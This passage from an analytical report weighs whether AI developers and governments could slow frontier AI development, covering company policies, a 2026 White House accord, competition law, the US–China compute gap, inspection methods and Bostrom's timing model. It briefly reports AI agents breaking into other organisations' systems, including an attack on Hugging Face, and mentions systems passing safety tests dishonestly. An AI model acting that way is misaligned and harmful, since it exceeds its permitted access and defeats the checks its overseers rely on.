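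In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic should stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but not because of its old policy, because a company that stopped for that reason would look as if it had sabotaged itself and now wanted to hold others back. He still thought people should hold Anthropic accountable for breaking promises. In a second article, he described the new policy as a plan of action instead of a set of commitments. He also quoted the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks voluntary self-governance has largely failed if Anthropic doesn't follow its own recommendations for the industry while it is ahead.

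OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety policies in 2025 that took their rivals' behaviour into account. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to lower its requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall danger. The framework also required OpenAI to halt development at its Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind went further in its February 2025 framework, writing that some safeguards help society much less if only one developer uses them, and that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same.

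None of the three texts thus committed its company to stay paused while a reckless competitor carried on. The Seoul promise made no exception for reckless competitors. If companies all reserve the right to loosen their rules when the others do, they could in principle keep each other careful, but only if they can see what the others are doing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic intends to publish a policy framework by that date on how fast AI research should go, in addition to its work on keeping dangerous models from release.

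### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, two and a half weeks after Amodei called for coordination, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei, Musk and Huang. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but didn't sign, according to *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times).

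The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

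The accord has no capability thresholds and no clause under which anyone would pause or slow down. Nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both comply while holding themselves to very different standards. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop shared standards. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes them as writing that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

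*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. I think that fairly describes what the accord does about speed. Its outside audits could still help a later agreement, because companies are more likely to slow down together if someone can confirm that the others have. But each company remains responsible for its own technology, and one that delays in order to fix a problem bears the full disadvantage of the delay.

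### Competition law

Even if companies wanted to slow down together, agreeing to do so might break the law. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against the harm to competition, but they treat some kinds, including price fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever the reasons behind them.

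The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output, in which case even a compelling safety argument would probably not save it. The firm thinks competitors who promise to slow down collectively face much more legal risk than competitors who invest jointly in safety research while each decides its own timetable. An existing law on joint research only partially protects companies that take the second approach.

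The agreements that would help most with a race also carry the greatest legal risk. Under the plan Amodei set out in September, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Holland & Knight gives the example of a checkpoint where a model that could exploit software weaknesses at a certain success rate would need to pass alignment checks before its developer went any further. That would be a threshold pause agreed between competitors. Joint safety research is easier to defend legally, but it doesn't stop a rival from using the time to get ahead.

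Amodei foresaw the problem and suggested in a footnote that governments could mediate or waive antitrust restrictions. On 18 September, six days after his essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Their statements committed the companies to very little, so I would not take the suit as proof that an agreement existed. But it does give every executive a reason to say less to competitors about the pace of development.

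Altman said that safety work need not wait for an antitrust waiver. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in November from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. They have some reason for caution, since a general exemption would let the largest AI companies discuss plans and might help them keep out smaller ones. A waiver limited to particular safety checkpoints, with officials present, would carry less of that risk.

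Legislation could avoid much of the difficulty, because companies don't have to agree on a threshold among themselves if a government sets one for everyone. But laws take time, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei arguing that companies should meanwhile work together voluntarily on standards, with embedded evaluators to verify compliance.

### Whether rivals slowed down

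In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude, which was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen before. He decided not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race, but OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later and the race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine he suspected the decision had been right, though "not totally clear-cut". There is no sign that OpenAI knew about it or would have waited if it had, so the episode mainly shows how little time one company can gain when a competitor is close behind.

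In the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, slowed other development and temporarily stopped work on its next Astra model, according to Holland & Knight. METR's measurements at Anthropic, which continued until late October, don't indicate that Anthropic slowed in response, though figures averaged over a year could hide a slowdown of a few weeks.

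Google endorsed pacing in September but kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker counts four new Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Also in September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", which Amodei gave as a reason for slowing down.

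These releases are good evidence that Hassabis's support for pacing did not keep Google's models off the market. They are weaker evidence of how Google would react to a rival's pause, because Google had probably started work on those models well before September and released the last one 12 days before Amodei announced Anthropic's postponement. They do not yet show whether Google, OpenAI or anyone else will postpone a training run because Anthropic did.

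Musk said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose not to release new capabilities, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding releases would do little to slow a race in which the most valuable use of a new model may be to build the next one. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that several OpenAI executives suggested leading laboratories should be willing to coordinate a voluntary slowdown if they needed it to build confidence in their safety measures. It also points to the money at stake, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public and each new capability could help to justify the next investment.

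A delay doesn't always lower a company's share price. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the postponement and the pause in releases. One morning's trading is very weak evidence, and the shares had fallen below their issue price the week before. Investors might also react differently if the company stopped for a year and Google took its customers.

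### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also make companies safer. In what he calls a race to the top, one company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and others copy it because they want the same staff, customers and reputation. He insists this doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's own evidence comes from recruiting. Many of the thousands of people Anthropic has tried to hire were attracted by one of its responsible practices. When one of them accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has seen a similar effect with customers and the press.

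Mowshowitz likes the tactic but wonders how reliable the signal is. People who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care about them. Amodei is also describing his own company's influence, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies that changed.

The history of responsible scaling policies is better evidence, because outsiders can check it. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and finds that these frameworks served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic says some companies have also installed filters like its own against biological weapons. Altman made a promise to admit outside evaluators on the same day as Amodei, though OpenAI's programme later turned out narrower than promised. Some of this might have happened without Anthropic,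 since governments and researchers were asking for the same things, but the order of events supports Amodei's account.

However, companies seem to copy practices that are cheap. Publishing a framework or filtering dangerous questions costs little compared with the income from a frontier model, and it can attract staff and customers. A pause would require companies to give up what they are competing for. None of the copied practices mentioned here required a company to delay its best model for long. When Anthropic considered safeguards that might have required a long delay, it stopped promising to adopt them on its own.

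Amodei admits that the strategy also has a drawback. A company has more influence on its rivals when it is ahead, but being ahead speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its record justifies the strategy overall. Mowshowitz isn't persuaded. He argues that by building ever more capable systems in order to lead on safety, Anthropic encourages others both to be safer and to hurry towards superintelligence, and he thinks even its own standards are badly inadequate. Karpf expects any new technology to develop in whatever direction is profitable unless regulation changes the incentives, and he notes that Anthropic was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

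In the break-even case, if copying lowers the less careful rival's risk from 30% to 20%, a pause that halves the careful company's risk lowers the total risk unless the rival is certain to overtake. The race to the top would then make it much safer for one company to pause. But if the same competition shortens the careful company's lead from six months to six weeks, that company will have less time to pause before the rival overtakes it.

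## Competition between countries

A country that slows down alone takes the same risk as a company that does. Suppose the United States spends a year making its AI safer while China carries on. If Chinese developers reach human-level AI during that year, the pause has delayed it by less than a year, and those developers have used none of the time to prepare. The Chinese government might also gain control of the most powerful technology. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns that AI could let authoritarian governments repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale and change the balance of power between nations. Amodei says in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* that he mainly fears such governments would use AI to gain "permanent military superiority". Someone can therefore believe that AI might cause a catastrophe and still think that slowing down alone would make things worse.

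The objection assumes that China is close behind, that its developers would keep their pace if American developers slowed down, and that Chinese AI would be more dangerous than American AI. The last assumption has some support. Most Chinese companies let anyone download their best models, which makes safeguards easier to remove, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* finds evidence that they rush out new models. But the agents that broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026 came from American companies. If nobody knows how to align human-level AI, an American system could be nearly as likely to escape control as a Chinese one. That would still leave the fear of what the Chinese government would do with a system that obeyed it.

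### How far behind China is

On Epoch AI's index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months and quotes David Sacks's estimate of six to nine. These figures may be slightly too low, because Epoch AI dates models by public release, and Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months beforehand. ChinaTalk would add about two months to account for this.

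Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reached a very different conclusion. According to Business Today (2026), it found that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead in March. Part of the disagreement comes from measuring the gap in scores instead of time. If the best model scores 160 and scores rise by 14 points a year, a seven-month lead equals about eight points, or 5%, so a small percentage gap can take months to close. The choice of tests matters too, because Stanford found that the two countries had swapped the lead several times since early 2025, which does not happen on Epoch AI's index.

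A single model release can also change how large the gap between countries looks for a few weeks. In July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, ranked third in the world on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that by late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on that index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and it predicts that the gap will reach as much as nine months. *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) compares American worries about Chinese AI to the late-1950s fear of a Soviet lead in missiles, which turned out not to exist.

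### What China would do without a leader to follow

Today's gap between American and Chinese models doesn't show what would happen if the United States slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, staff and data from what they get from America. The latter includes smuggled chips, espionage, training environments bought from the suppliers American developers use, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

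ChinaTalk calls all this drafting, after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. Its estimate starts from the top American companies having about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated from published distillation experiments that copying shortens that lead by about six and a half months. Without anyone to follow, Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind. The evidence on distillation is limited, so the estimate could easily be wrong by several months.

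Some Chinese executives also think copying has limits. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he thought copying Claude could at best keep narrowing the gap and would make it hard to overtake. His reasoning supports the view that China would slow down if America did, but the ban also means that one of China's richest technology companies is learning to manage without American models.

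### How long a one-sided slowdown could last

Amodei accepts that democracies can't slow down by more than their lead. If they do, he writes in a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Chinese projects that have not slowed "will pull ahead". For example, if the American lead is seven months and China keeps advancing at its normal speed, the United States can delay by at most seven months without falling behind.

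| American speed | China catches up after | Delay gained by then |
|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 7 months | 7 months |
| Half the normal speed | 14 months | 7 months |
| Three quarters of the normal speed | 28 months | 7 months |

A gentler slowdown lasts longer, but the total delay before China catches up always equals the lead. On these assumptions, the United States acting alone can't gain the extra year or two that Amodei wants. It would also have to use up its whole lead, leaving no margin for error in estimating how far ahead it was.

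However, the assumption that China would keep its normal speed is pessimistic. If Chinese developers had to reach today's American level by themselves, they might need 13 or 14 months instead of seven. They would keep whatever they had already copied, so the real figure is probably between the two.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, estimates that the United States has nine times China's computing power for AI, a lower figure than ChinaTalk's, and that one leading American company has about three and a half times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because research doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power, he thinks this advantage would make the American company's research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If he is right, the American company could work at little more than half its full speed and still keep pace with its Chinese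 rival.

The United States would also have far more computing power left for running AI. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and uses half of it for research. If the United States has nine units and uses the same amount for research, it has 8.5 units left, 17 times China's 0.5. This would be a great economic and military advantage even if Chinese models were equally good. But the advantage would be much smaller if China had built a far more capable system. Parrack's estimate of research speed doesn't account for breakthroughs that need little computing power.

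### Buying time with chips and secrecy

The United States' lead limits how long it can slow down alone, so Amodei wants to make that lead "as large as possible". He would stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on smuggling, and ban large-scale distillation. He argues that China makes too few chips to build more powerful models than America's without American chips.

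The controls have had gaps. The US government blocks sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China but allows sales of the H200 to approved Chinese buyers, with a 25% surcharge. Some H200s were shipped in July 2026. Chinese companies could also rent American chips in foreign data centres. The Commerce Department has since tightened the rules on renting, and Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that the Chinese developer Zhipu postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. That suggests the controls can gain some time, but they also give Chinese companies a reason to switch to Huawei chips, as DeepSeek is trying to do.

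Distillation is harder to stop because customers need to see what a model produces. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. ChinaTalk reports that early evidence at Anthropic suggests the data that distillers collect has fallen by 90 to 99%. It also reports that people testing OpenAI's defences recovered hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. However, resellers still offer access to Claude in China through foreign intermediaries. When a model writes software, customers can see the code and many of the steps it took. A copier can run the code, keep what works and train on it without seeing the reasoning. This gap in the defences matters more than most because better coding models are especially useful for speeding up AI research.

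Theft of the models could end the lead overnight. Parrack warns that companies are not on course to protect their models against a hostile state and would probably need government help. A slowdown would give them time to improve security, so it could preserve a lead as well as use one up.

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that Americans will ever feel far enough ahead to slow down. In Washington she asked people who wanted a bigger lead first how big it had to be, and nobody had a clear answer. They can always find another Chinese strength to worry about, such as electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but this can't make up for its lack of advanced chips. Her argument points to a weakness in Amodei's plan, because a larger lead makes a slowdown safer only if the government decides beforehand how much of that lead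 to give up.

### Whether these measures make a deal harder

Lifland thinks a lead of a year or so would not be enough and therefore wants an agreement with China. The measures that protect the lead could make an agreement harder to reach. The two governments' first formal talks on AI, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. American officials wanted to discuss AI escaping control. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese side treated this as almost theoretical and changed the subject to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, says Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap".

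Chinese commentators made a similar complaint in 2026. According to Alberto, the state newspaper Global Times said Amodei's September plan would preserve an American monopoly. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out in June that Anthropic had called for a slowdown days after reportedly filing to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. A commercial motive makes the safety argument easier for Beijing to dismiss, though it wouldn't make the argument wrong.

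China can also retaliate. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Washington hesitates to tighten chip controls partly because China limits exports of rare earths, metals used in missiles, drones and other high-tech products. The American data-centre boom also depends on Chinese components.

Pressure might still help if it came with an offer. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and proposes threatening to throttle trade to get limits that bind both countries. Washington could also promise to ease some chip controls once inspectors confirmed that both sides had slowed down. That would give Beijing something to gain, whereas open-ended controls look like the containment that Chinese officials already suspect. Easing controls would also give up some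 of the American lead, so the inspections would have to be reliable.

### Amodei's ladder of agreements

Amodei wants the United States to negotiate while keeping its export controls. The Los Angeles Times sets out the four levels of agreement in his September essay. Only the first column of the table, ordered from easiest to hardest, is his.

| Agreement | What each country would give up | What the other would need to check |
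|---|---|---|
| Ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Very little | Whether models refuse to help |
| Test models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks, perhaps through a global standards body | Some time and secrecy | Whether the tested model is the one released |
| Limit the speed of recursive self-improvement | The chance of a sudden, enormous lead | How developers use AI in their own research |
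| Substantially slow or pause all frontier development | Most progress at the frontier | Chips, data centres, training and research |

He argues that a speed limit that slowed progress from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and might make AI much safer. He compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country able to deter the other.

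The comparison works best for a country that mainly wants to avoid falling behind. Suppose self-improving AI speeds up progress tenfold and the United States reaches that stage seven months before China. By the time China gets there, the United States has made 70 months' worth of normal progress. If both countries had agreed to go no faster than three times the normal speed, the United States would have made 21 months' worth. It keeps its lead either way, but with the limit China has less reason to fear that it can never catch up. A president who hopes for a decisive victory, as Trump's "Whoever wins AI, wins" suggests, would give up a lot by agreeing to the limit.

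By the same numbers, a country that secretly broke the limit would make more than three times as much progress as one that kept it, so each country would want strict inspections. If the speed limit were a waiting period, inspectors would have to see what developers do with unreleased models.

Amodei calls an agreement on the highest level "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the scale of AI training and stopped dangerous research until development could go ahead safely. People could keep using today's beneficial AI. The United States would give up its technological lead,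 and both countries would have to accept inspections that might reveal secrets. Lifland lists this draft among the deals he would try to negotiate during an American pause.

### How countries could check each other

Inspectors would first need to know where the chips are. They could count advanced chips as they left the factory, record each sale and visit buildings at random to see whether the chips were still there. PauseAI argues that this is feasible because the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control most of the supply chain. But smuggled chips would be missing from the records, and inspectors would need access to Chinese factories to count Huawei's. So export controls make later counting harder if they push China to produce more of its own chips.

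Large data centres are difficult to hide because they need special buildings and a lot of electricity. Inspectors would also have to find out what a known data centre is being used for. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering customers' questions usually needs much smaller groups of chips. Monitors on the cables between chips could therefore help inspectors tell the two uses apart.

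To check a training run, inspectors could require the developer to save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data used between them. They would then rerun randomly chosen stretches of training between copies and check whether the results matched. If a developer falsified 50 stretches and inspectors reran 5% of all stretches, the chance of missing every false one would be 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Inspectors could not use this method to find a training run at an undeclared site.

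Better algorithms make an undeclared data center easier to hide. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts. If better algorithms cut the operations needed by two-thirds each year, the same training would take about 3,600 chips and 5 megawatts after two years, and about 1,200 chips after three.

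The research that produces better algorithms is even harder to detect, because much of it needs only a few chips. A ban on dangerous research, like the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would have to rely partly on interviews, protection for whistleblowers and intelligence about what leading researchers are working on. China and the United States would both find this intrusive, and neither could be sure it had found all the banned research. An agreement could still be useful if it made cheating slow enough for the other side to notice and respond.

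Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on AI risk, told Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that no one can confirm with confidence, using today's technology, that China has stopped. He thinks a formal treaty has no chance because the Senate would have to ratify it, and he expects Trump and Xi to act only after an AI accident has killed many people. IFP recommends using the existing talks to prepare verification measures now. If verification equipment takes a year or two to build, as supporters of Plan A expect, governments that waited for an accident would have to negotiate without it.

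### The talks in late 2026

Relations had improved slightly after the failed talks in Switzerland. In November 2024 the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

On 20 September, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that they did not discuss chip export controls. Leaving these out made a small agreement easier to reach, but they had dominated the 2024 talks.

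Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, then met in Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) report in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Both governments did announce a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. Amodei welcomed the incident channel in his November essay.

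Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would have to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on, before the channel could work well. One likely incident is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, and the channel might keep such an accident from looking like a deliberate attack. Each government could also learn from these reports how often the other's developers lose control of their systems, which matters for any later limit.

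Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said the dialogue would also aim to share good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he said the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the meeting included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi had called on both countries to work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

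Xi's words are more encouraging than the Chinese position in 2024, but he did not offer to slow Chinese development. Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel after the September summit that its modest results might be close to the most the two countries' relations allow. He thinks China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept a limit now.

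## The costs of waiting

Even if the United States and China slowed down together and neither fell behind, people in both countries would get the benefits of advanced AI later. Some patients would die before treatments that could have saved them became available. Incomes would grow more slowly. The world would also spend longer exposed to pandemics, wars and other dangers that better technology might have reduced. Whether a delay is worth these losses depends on how much risk it removes and on whose interests count.

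### How much risk a year has to remove

About 60 million people die each year, some 0.7% of everyone alive. Suppose that safe advanced AI would prevent nearly all these deaths and that unsafe AI would kill everyone. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if developers go ahead now, and *p*′ the chance after a year's delay. A random person alive today survives with probability 1 − *p* without the delay and 0.993 × (1 − *p*′) with it, so the delay pays if

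*p* − *p*′ > 0.007 × (1 − *p*′).

That means a cut of about 0.7 percentage points when the risk is small. A slightly smaller cut is enough when the risk is large, because some of the people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

| Risk without the delay | The delay pays if the risk falls below | Share of the risk it must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 70% |
| 4% | 3.3% | 17% |
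| 10% | 9.4% | 6% |
| 50% | 49.6% | 0.7% |

Someone who puts the risk at 10% should therefore favor a one-year delay unless safety research is almost useless. At 1%, the delay would have to remove most of the risk to be worthwhile, and below 0.7% it would not be worthwhile even if it removed all the risk. In the earlier readiness example, even the tenth year of delay would still be worthwhile, but only barely, if every failure to be ready ended in catastrophe.

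The sum counts deaths, not years of life lost. If AI cured diseases but left ageing alone, a person it saved at 80 might gain ten years, while the average person would lose about 40 in a catastrophe. The break-even cut would then be a quarter as large, or about 0.2 points. If AI also ended ageing, an 80-year-old who died just before that would lose as much as anyone, and the break-even cut would stay near 0.7 points. It would halve if AI could prevent only half of all deaths, or if half the people who needed the treatments could never get them.

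The calculation leaves out benefits of AI that would increase the risk reduction needed to justify a delay, such as curing nonfatal illnesses, ending poverty and preventing other catastrophes. If those catastrophes had a 0.1% chance of killing everyone in a given year, the delay would have to reduce the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points more. The calculation also excludes people not yet born.

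### Bostrom's model

Nick Bostrom, who has long warned about human extinction, works out a much fuller version of this calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people now alive (a "person-affecting view") and leaves future generations for later work.

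He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and would have about 1,400 if medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. A reader took the first figure as a claim about which risks are acceptable, and Bostrom replied, in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that it shows only when life expectancy goes up.

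The more useful question is how long to wait. In his basic timing model, people die at a constant yearly rate *m*₀ (1/40) before the launch and *m*₁ (1/1,400) after a successful one. Safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. If *k* is the continuous rate of that progress, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *k*).

Progress of 10% a year makes *k* about 0.105, so the launch should come when the risk falls to 18.6%. That takes eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and more than nine years if it starts at 50%.

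Bostrom then adds a discount rate of 3% a year, so distant years count for less, and a quality weight that counts life after a successful launch as twice as good as life now. He also gives extra years less value as a life gets longer, since most people would care more about living to 40 instead of 30 than about living to 1,400 instead of 1,390.

| Starting risk | Yearly safety progress | Basic model | With discounting | And better lives | And diminishing value |
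|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 6.8 months | 7.5 months | No wait | 4.4 months |
| 20% | 10% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | No wait | 1.1 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 1% | No wait | 29.1 years | No wait | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |

The longest waits come when the starting risk is high and progress is moderate, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and usually pointless if it is very slow. With every adjustment included, if the risk starts at 50% and shrinks by 10% of its current level each year, a person would wait 8.4 years before launch and then accept a 21% chance that everyone dies. If the risk shrinks by only 1% a year, the accepted risk is 48%.

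One input, a constant annual death rate of 1/40, makes waiting look more harmful than it is. It implies that 2.5% of people, about 200 million, die each year, which is more than three times the real number. The rate is a fair average over a lifetime but much too high for the next decade. Using the real rate of about 0.75% in the basic formula lengthens the wait from eight months to 11 years. That is too long, because the death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, but even a flat 1% gives a wait of almost nine years. Anyone who uses Bostrom's tables to argue for short delays ought to correct for this.

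### Hurry first, then pause

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system they could deploy, for the same reasons that favour a late pause. He assumes that researchers would cut the remaining risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that.

In one scenario, the capability is five years away, the risk starts at 50%, and safety research removes 5% of it a year until then. The best pause before deployment is 1.3 years, when the fast progress ends. If the decision-maker can also speed up development, the best strategy, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to skip the five years entirely and still pause for 1.3 years.

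His rates imply a risk at launch of about 26% with the rush and 20% without it. Rushing is still better in his calculation, partly because 12% of people would die in those five years at the death rate he uses. At the real rate, about 4% would die, which is less than the six percentage points of extra risk, so the case for rushing would depend mainly on discounting and on how much better life would become.

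The strategy also needs someone who can hold back a finished system for 16 months. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But leads last only a few months, so unless rivals or governments join in, such a pause is much shorter than the one his scenario calls for.

Safety testing can make the best pause longer or shorter. When Bostrom adds regular safety tests to a scenario with 10% yearly progress before the capability arrives, the average pause grows from 1.5 to 3 years and the risk at launch falls from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raise the risk slightly. In both, people do better by acting on evidence than by fixing a date, which supports ending a pause when a condition is met rather than on a set date. However, his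 model allows for imperfect tests but not for systems that try to pass them dishonestly.

Better ordinary medicine would mean fewer deaths during a delay. Suppose the system already exists and its risk is 50%. If death rates fell to 1/1,400 before anyone deployed it, the best pause would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 with a lower discount rate. One reader fairly complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such medical progress is, although it would change his answer so much. The size of the effect suggests that people who want a long delay have a reason to support research on ageing.

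### How a pause could backfire

These results apply to an ideal pause. Bostrom thinks a real pause could do more harm than good, and not only through overhang, lost leads and public disillusion after a false alarm. A clumsy law could impose paperwork that slows useful products without making dangerous ones safer. If it exempted national security, AI work might move into military programmes, with more secrecy and less democratic control. A pause could also cause a recession, or leave the world facing today's AI-enabled dangers for longer without better AI to defend against them.

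The risk of a failed pause counts against pausing because nobody can guarantee success in advance. Another reader objected that most of this list describes failed pauses, much as PauseAI replied to Belrose. But if a pause has a one in four chance of adding two points of risk and otherwise removes one point, its average benefit is only 0.25 points, which isn't enough to justify a year's delay under the break-even calculation.

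### Replies to Bostrom

Olle Häggström was appalled by Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want, even though many people care about what happens after their own death. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. His main complaint is that the paper doesn't discuss consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a gamble.

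Jan Kulveit made a similar point about preferences, adding that people may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that a patient decides about surgery too, and can still use an analysis of the odds. He also said he sees the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complicated ethics. Oliver Habryka was not satisfied, because the paper often states its conclusions without repeating that they depend on this view. Habryka has a point, since the abstract names the view only after declaring that superintelligence is like surgery and not like Russian roulette.

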